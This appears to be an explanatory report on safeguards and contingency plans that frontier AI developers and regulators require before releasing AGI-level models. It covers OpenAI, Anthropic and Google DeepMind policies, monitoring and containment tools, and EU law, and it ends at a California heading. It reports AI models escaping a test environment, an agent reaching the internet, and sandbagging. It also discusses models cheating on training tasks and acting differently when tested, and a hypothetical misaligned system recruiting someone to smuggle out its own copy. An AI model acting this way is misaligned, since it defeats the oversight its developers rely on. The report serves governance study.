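# Safeguards and contingency plans required before AGI is deployed

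## What counts as AGI, deployment, a safeguard and a contingency plan

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The companies trying to build one, several governments and some outside researchers say that certain protections must be in place before such a system is used, along with a plan for what to do if it causes serious harm anyway. Their proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They also use ordinary words in different senses, so two organisations that both demand safeguards "before deployment" can mean dates several months apart.

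### AGI, and the thresholds that stand in for it

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes a 1997 definition from the field of international security, under which AGI would be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels instead. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a Level 1 system does about as well as an unskilled person. Level 2 matches the median skilled adult across most tasks, Level 3 reaches the 90th percentile, Level 4 reaches the 99th, and Level 5 outperforms every human.

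These definitions can classify the same machine differently. A model that outscored most professionals on written tasks but needed a person to check every step might rank high on DeepMind's levels and still fail to meet OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomy. OpenAI's definition also doesn't exclude physical labour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, instead prepares for a Level 4 system, which is defined only by non-physical tasks. There is also no settled way to measure progress. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, treats the levels as a first step that still lacks empirical grounding. Finally, there may be no single arrival to prepare for. In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) think human-level AGI could be one point in a series of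 upheavals, on the way to systems more capable than large organisations of people.

"Before AGI" is therefore a poor deadline, since no engineer could tell on which day it had passed. Developers' working policies instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance by the developer, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. In the process Shah and colleagues describe, the developer picks an ability that would let someone cause severe harm, assembles tasks to represent it, and ties the threshold to a score on those tasks. The developer then forecasts when a model will reach that score and works backwards to decide when to start on the safeguards. The time a safeguard takes to build and test before anyone can rely on it is its lead time.

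The two most important levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's Astra became the first model the company put in that class.

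With thresholds, nobody had to decide whether Astra was AGI. That makes them convenient, but they cover only the dangers that someone thought to list.

### From training to general release

Developers first pretrain a frontier model, teaching it to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards it for doing them well. Much of this training now prepares models to work as agents, which carry out long jobs by running code and operating other software. Developers test the model throughout. Internal deployment follows, when the company that built the model uses it inside the company. External deployment, or release, makes the model available to people outside the company, sometimes to a small group first.

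Astra's path from training to release was less orderly than that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to RL training on the latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on the largest planned run while the company experimented at smaller scale. The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced plans for limited and general release more or less together. A small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that a broadly available version was "coming soon". Some of the larger training runs were for future versions, so OpenAI was preparing to release one version of Astra while still training its successors.

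OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The stages differ mainly in what the model can access. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the model trains without live internet access. Once employees start using it for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI regards this move to internal deployment, which happens before any public release, as a big jump in risk.

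This stage of internal use can last weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, which staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal use is also a form of testing, which complicates any rule that a model must be tested before it is used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on those failures.

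"Before deployment" can therefore mean any of four deadlines, and calls to use the earliest are growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns of risks that now emerge during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

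| Deadline | What is new once it passes | Example of a check at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Abilities that nobody has yet tested | Safety documentation, which OpenAI wants as a requirement |
| Before internal use | Access to company systems and the internet | Tests of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions (EconoTimes) |
| Before limited release | Outside users whom the developer has selected | Choice of who gets advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI) |
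| Before general release | Users with every kind of motive | Outside testing of the most capable models (EconoTimes) |

A company that meets only the last of these may have run a poorly protected model on its own systems for weeks.

### Misuse and unintended action

Which deadline matters most depends on where the harm comes from. Shah and colleagues classify harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system has bad intent and knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give answers that satisfy human checkers even though it has the information to tell that the answers are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely, to include biases that a model picked up in training. Shah and colleagues also name two other sources of harm but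 set them aside. They think ordinary engineering practice can deal with most honest mistakes, and that harms arising from the interaction of many people and systems call for new norms or institutions.

Alignment, the remedy for the second problem, means making an AI system behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. OpenAI divided Astra's risks along the same line and pointed out that unauthorised action by the model is a danger inside the company as well as after release. Hostile customers get access only after release, though a thief could copy the model earlier. Concern about misalignment is therefore a reason to set the earlier deadlines for safeguards. The worst outcome of misalignment is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

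Solving misalignment does not solve misuse and may make it worse, because a system that faithfully follows instructions will also follow harmful ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They do not think this conflict is unavoidable in principle, but for now they would rely heavily on other measures, above all good governance. The two dangers can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

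### Alignment, monitoring and isolation

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from a model, whether it is built into the model, placed around it or adopted by the organisation. OpenAI groups its own safeguards into alignment, monitoring and security. For example, an AI agent tidying a firm's expense records might run into a locked payroll folder. If alignment has worked, the agent reports the lock and stops instead of looking for a password. For monitoring, a separate program follows the agent's actions and freezes the session if the agent tries to email payroll data. Security isolation means that the agent's account never had permission to open the folder or to send email outside the firm.

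Alignment, isolation and monitoring are each unreliable alone. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concedes that developers cannot yet rely on alignment research alone to prevent harm. Isolation has also failed, most visibly in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In OpenAI's monitoring set-up, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. False alarms can also interrupt legitimate work.

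Developers combine layers of safeguards and change the mix between training and release. During training, before anyone can vouch for the model's alignment, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring. After release, it relies more on alignment and on classifiers (automated filters that screen requests and actions), because the public cannot use a model that is kept isolated.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups safeguards differently and covers only misuse. It puts data filtering and later training at the model level, monitoring and access control at the deployment level, and pre-deployment evaluations at the governance level. An evaluation doesn't block anything by itself, so it works as a safeguard only if somebody is prepared to act on a bad result.

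A developer can write a safety case to show that its safeguards are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the claim of acceptable safety to a given context, so a case for use by a few hundred engineers would not cover use by the public. Shah and colleagues distinguish between arguing that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and arguing that testers attacked the safeguards hard and found them strong enough. The first argument is easier, but a developer can no longer make it once the model crosses the capability threshold. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for now, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

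### Contingency plans

A contingency plan specifies in advance who does what if a serious AI incident happens. It is for cases where safeguards are not enough, just as an evacuation plan is for fires that a building's sprinklers don't control.

OpenAI described a small example in August 2026. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, which have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that something is wrong.

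The company also has a containment tool called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Containment means stopping an AI system's actions or limiting what it can reach once something has gone wrong. A person may still have to decide to give the instruction, so a fast tool is of little use without a rule about who gives it and when. 日本時事新聞 describes a September case in which monitors took no more than 15 minutes to catch an agent reaching the internet, and a person was looking into it three minutes later, yet the work continued for about two and a half hours.

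### Why an open-weight release cannot be undone

Monitoring and containment depend on the developer still running the model. Customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can filter requests, close an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, are available for anyone to download. Copies then run on computers the developer doesn't know about, and the developer cannot recall them by taking down the original file.

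That leaves only the protections inside the model, and a new owner can train the model further, or fine-tune it. In October 2026 AISI published a test of one such protection in open-weight protein models, the removal of dangerous material from the pretraining data. The filtering was effective and selective, but might not survive fine-tuning. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) lists the difficulty of stopping capabilities from spreading as one reason frontier models are hard to regulate. For an open-weight model, then, everything required before general release must be ready before the first public download. The contingency plan cannot rely on shutting the model down, so it has to rely on defences elsewhere, such as quickly fixing the software flaws that the model could exploit. Theft of a closed model's parameters would leave its developer in much the same position.

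### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on which safeguards and plans are necessary, and by when. Written policies and laws show what organisations have promised or are required to do, but not whether they do it. A published contingency plan shows who is responsible for each task, but not how well the plan would work under pressure. Theoretical arguments can explain why a protection must be in place before the danger arises, if their premises hold, and surveys can show how widely experts accept those premises.

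Controlled tests are the best guide to whether a particular safeguard withstands a particular attack, but only under conditions the tester chose. Incidents are valuable because they happen outside those conditions, though outsiders hear only of those that somebody noticed and disclosed. When a company delays training or a release, it shows that stopping is possible and roughly what the company loses by it, but it is much harder to know what the delay prevented. Crisis exercises expose confusion over who decides. Nuclear power offers decades of experience with emergency planning, but engineers understand nuclear accidents far better than they understand AI failures.

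## What developers' policies and outside proposals require before release

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all began with capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) calls the promises attached to those thresholds "if-then" commitments, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own September 2023 policy. The policies have since diverged on how far a company may take a model before the protections are ready, and on what it must do if it can't get them ready.

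### What OpenAI requires at High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with what that person could have done with 2021 tools. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or can do the whole job itself once connected to the right equipment.

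OpenAI requires strong security against theft for every model it rates High, even while the model is still in development. A High rating in biology or cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Only a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model that hacks well and can act alone for long periods might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitors, and OpenAI would then lose track of every other risk.

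For self-improvement, the High threshold triggers only the security requirement. This is a little odd, because the threshold describes a model that would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would, and a company would use such a model heavily on its own systems. As a possible response to long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a written report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High, but a report is a weaker requirement than a working safeguard.

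Several abilities closely tied to loss of control have no threshold. OpenAI listed self-replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety test) as "research categories" because it thought the threats were not yet understood well enough to measure. It promised to study these abilities and to make sure its safety argument still held if a model showed signs of undermining safeguards.

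To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses, with the best available tools attached. It treats the score as a lower bound, since outsiders may later find ways to get more out of the model. If the result is unclear, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. Staff then prepare a second report on safeguards, in which they list each plausible route to severe harm, match a safeguard to it and explain how they would know that the safeguard works. OpenAI suggests, for example, that testers could check a monitor by training an agent to be hostile and seeing whether the monitor catches it. To check a sandbox, they could put the model in an easier one with known weaknesses, on the theory that a model that can't escape from the easy one won't escape from the real one.

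The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy and what remaining risk to accept, and can do so without waiting for the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Version 2 also gave safety drills lower priority, in favour of having OpenAI's own testers continuously attack the safeguards.

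At the Critical level, in all three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't contain that standard. OpenAI had no Critical model in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. Taken literally, the rule keeps the halt in place until OpenAI decides which safeguards and controls would be sufficient and puts them in writing.

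This became a practical matter in 2026. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical four days after restarting its largest training run. Its announcement of the rating included a section on the safeguards such a model requires and still linked to the company's post about the 2025 framework. Whether the restart complied with that framework depends on whether those safeguards amount to the missing standard, and no one outside OpenAI is responsible for deciding that.

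OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. According to this document, it and the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the compliance document depends on legal thresholds for computing power. When announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

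### OpenAI's rules for each stage

The rules OpenAI published in November 2026 depend on a model's stage rather than its abilities. During research, according to 日本時事新聞, the company puts three barriers around a frontier model. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

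OpenAI gives three reasons for being this strict before any customer is involved. The model hasn't finished its safety training. Researchers sometimes run it on a larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. And a training run involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

Before employees may use the model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and its "monitorability", meaning how easily an overseer can tell what the model is doing. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing anything down. Some tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model would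 have behaved. Employees get the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public will. By default, employees using Codex must also have an automated reviewer that checks risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user.

For a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks on the safeguards, and publishes a summary of the results. Outsiders also test the most capable models. OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use again in case the model's behaviour has changed. After release, investigators look for patterns of misuse across several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time would miss. OpenAI gives some of its strongest abilities only to vetted users, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence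 at any stage falls short of its standard.

### Safety cases before a training run

OpenAI wants safety documentation for every frontier RL run, whether or not the model has reached a threshold for dangerous abilities. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, summarises what the documentation should contain.

The alignment part aims to keep training from teaching bad behaviour. People and automated reviewers check the training data, and agents look for flawed exercises that would let a model score well by cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The containment part covers the sandbox and the research systems underneath it, and requires tamper-proof records of what agents did in training, evaluation and internal use. The monitoring part requires a system that catches nearly all the known kinds of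 misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

After the training team makes its case, another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the team has to reply. The case then goes to senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The managers responsible for the training are accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, as *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) also reports. OpenAI should have a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on the case if someone later finds a problem that undermines it, such as a new security vulnerability. After a serious incident, the company should quickly notify affected outsiders and publish its findings.

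The veto is a real change from the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the safety group no power to block anything. Under the guidelines, the head of safety could stop a training run that the head of research wanted. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the guidelines spread power only within the company. They are also newer and looser than the framework. 卜 reports that OpenAI is still putting them into practice and expects to keep revising them.

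### Anthropic's change of approach

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to hold back a model or pause training if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and when a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next level's safeguards. Anthropic writes that it wanted this requirement to give the whole company a reason to finish the safeguards.

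ASL-3 is the level for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The policy's public change log still includes the October 2024 plans for this level (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic would vet users who needed looser restrictions. Filters would check requests and answers in real time, slower monitors would check them again afterwards, and a rapid-response team would patch any newly discovered jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions). To protect the model's parameters, Anthropic would require more than one person to approve access and would plant fake copies to expose intruders.

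Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It regards this as a success because the deadline pushed it to build better filters at a reasonable cost. That month, it also narrowed the security standard it had to meet by editing a footnote. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may well have been.

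The system was harder to apply at its higher levels. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in later. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that it was getting hard to rule this out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

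Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic decided that defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet would defeat the purpose, so it rewrote the policy instead.

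Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other work. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals but that they aren't "hard commitments". Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report explaining what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. The report must cover any gap between Anthropic's actual safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

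Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) no longer obliges the company to pause. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, "even if not required by the RSP", but any company can do that without a policy. Whether or not it makes sense to promise to pause alone, dropping the promise changed what outsiders can hold Anthropic to. Launching a model without the required safeguards used to breach the policy, whereas Anthropic can now do so and still comply fully if it discloses the gap.

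Disclosure is more useful when outsiders check it, and the policy's rules on outside review have become stricter. Version 3 requires outside experts to review Risk Reports in certain circumstances, with little or no redaction, and to publish their assessment. In February, Anthropic's models did not yet meet the conditions for requiring a review. Version 3.2, issued two months later, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

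The revised policy also has a threshold for AI research, which version 3.1 defines as AI doubling the overall rate of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 pace would take one. In November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. Using forecasts gives developers more time to prepare safeguards, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores.

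OpenAI's nearest equivalent threshold is much harder to reach. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The second condition is a fivefold speed-up, compared with Anthropic's twofold one, although the companies measure from different baselines.

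### Google DeepMind's framework and research plan

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. These levels cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind tests for early warning signs so that it can respond before a model reaches one of these levels.

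When a model reaches one of these levels, the company recommends how tightly to secure its parameters, with the tightest security for models that could automate AI research. It also reviews a safety case before external launch and, for the AI research levels, before large-scale internal deployment. An internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough. The framework therefore includes a check before internal use, while OpenAI's self-improvement threshold includes only security. However, the framework lacks the check before training that OpenAI now proposes.

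The framework is more tentative about misalignment. Google DeepMind's approach is to automatically monitor a model's written reasoning for as long as the model needs to reason in writing to cause serious harm. It regards what to do after that as a research problem.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's 2025 plan, examines that problem further. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose much the same layers as the other two companies: training models to refuse, filtering, monitoring, vetted access and protection against theft. Against misalignment, developers would first use AI systems to help people judge work too complicated to judge unaided, so that training rewards good behaviour and not just convincing behaviour. In case that fails, they would also treat the model as an untrusted insider, giving it only the access it needs and monitoring what it does. The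 plan is a research agenda and doesn't commit Google to having any of these safeguards working by a certain date.

| Policy | What triggers it | What it requires | Before which step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A set level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Security in all three areas; misuse safeguards in the first two; misalignment safeguards in cybersecurity | Security during development, misuse safeguards before release, misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use | Chief executive or delegate, on advice; the board can reverse |
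| OpenAI, Critical | A higher level in the same areas | Safeguards to a standard that OpenAI must specify | Further development | As above |
| OpenAI, safety-case guidelines | Any frontier RL run | A written case on alignment, containment and monitoring | Starting or continuing the run | Senior managers, each with a veto |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A capability threshold | The next AI Safety Level | Launch and, at some levels, further training | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
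| Anthropic, version 3 | A regular schedule, plus thresholds | Risk Reports, a public roadmap and Anthropic's own planned safeguards | No automatic stop | Anthropic; its Trust can request outside review |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Security for the parameters and a safety case | Release and, for AI research abilities, large-scale internal use | An internal governance body |

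### Common ground and disagreements

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies it covered tested for the full extent of a model's abilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. All three also set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were too weak, said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, and expected to revise their policies as they learned more. A 2025 edition covered twelve companies.

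Much of that list still holds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all check whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons or speed up AI research. They also protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft and combine refusals, filters and monitoring against misuse after release. This overlap is fairly good evidence of what the industry considers practical, but weaker evidence that the measures are sufficient, because the companies borrowed from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that it took ideas from Anthropic and Meta.

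Of the common elements, the halt has weakened most. OpenAI still requires one at Critical, though it lacks a standard, as described above, and Anthropic has made its own optional. For internal use, OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for models with strong hacking ability, while Google DeepMind requires a safety case for models with strong research ability. Both rules make sense, but neither company's framework includes the other's, so a model with both abilities would face different requirements depending on which company built it.

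All three policies also leave some room for what competitors do. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has its separate list for the industry. Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they may do little for society unless other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI's version has the clearest limits, but staying more protective than a rival requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

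### Proposals that would bind every developer

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, proposed a stricter scheme in 2025 under which governments would decide which systems may be deployed. The scheme sorts AI systems into risk tiers by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system weak in all three needs no permission. If it is strong in one, regulators may ask for a safety case before deployment, depending on the use. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training with a national authority, then provide a safety case and pass independent audits before deployment.

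The institute defines AGI as a system strong in all three. The authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. Before deployment, the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level, and that the system was controllable, secure against attack, aligned with human values and robust to malicious use. The system would also need an off switch that nobody could remove, which seems to rule out open-weight release. The institute would also prohibit any such system trained with more than 10^27 computing operations, or running at more than 10^20 operations a second, until governments agreed internationally to raise the cap.

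The scheme avoids a weakness of the company policies, under which each developer decides whether it has met its own conditions. It also covers general-purpose systems that are dangerous in ways nobody listed. But "strong in generality" is at least as hard to measure as help with a biological weapon, which Anthropic found hard to measure. The limits on computing power are much easier to enforce, but they are only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods produce more capable systems with the same number of operations. A regulator would also need people who could judge a safety case for a kind of system that its own developers don't fully understand.

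According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed common limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each successive limit, every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would cover monitorability. OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help decide when a model had reached a limit. The proposal leaves open what the first limit would be and what a developer would have to do to pass.

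### Whether companies do what they have written

A published policy at least gives people something to compare a company's conduct with. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, after a year under its first policy. It found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. They were small, and the company deserves some credit for publishing them, but it chose what to examine, judged the results itself, and then relaxed the policy by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

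The reports about OpenAI are more serious. A New York Times investigation, which ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), found that two employees had warned executives about poor security months before the company's models escaped from testing in July 2026. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. The *Preparedness Framework*, which promises to investigate employees' concerns about compliance, was in force throughout.

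David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned and argued publicly that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next, rather than a missing rule. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

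The people who apply a policy can also leave or lose their jobs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI dismissed all three in the autumn of 2026. Wang had co-led the programme on safety cases. They argue that the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is a safety mechanism, and that their abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to use it. They are parties to a dispute, and OpenAI may see the events differently. But the dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines depends on employees feeling free to raise concerns, since one who fears being fired will not write a very searching report.

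Outside inspection would help, and OpenAI has started to allow some. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include procedures for settling disputes and publishing the assessors' findings.

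## What laws require before release and after an incident

A company can rewrite its own safety policy at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but governments have begun to turn parts of these policies into legal duties. These laws cover what a developer must have ready before it releases a model and how soon it must tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The reporting rules are nearly always more precise than the release rules, because legislators can set a deadline such as 72 hours, but few have tried to specify how good a safeguard must be.

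### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is optional. A developer that doesn't sign must prove equivalent compliance another way, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

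The Code's safety and security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, calls for two documents. The first is a safety framework, which the company must approve at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. In it, the company defines tiers of risk by measurable abilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and explains which risks it would accept. The second is a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to release the model and list the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials don't have to rely on the scores alone.

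The Model Report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version by then and submit the full report up to 15 business days later. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator has the complete argument for its safety.

Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This commitment is stronger than a duty to publish a plan, and it covers training and internal use as well as release, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

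The Code comes closest to demanding a particular safeguard in its rules on theft. Security must be designed to hold against outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also protect against insiders, which the Code defines to include an AI model trying to copy itself out. This sets a minimum, but one far below what it would take to keep out state hackers, which RAND thought no company could currently do.

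After a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

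### California

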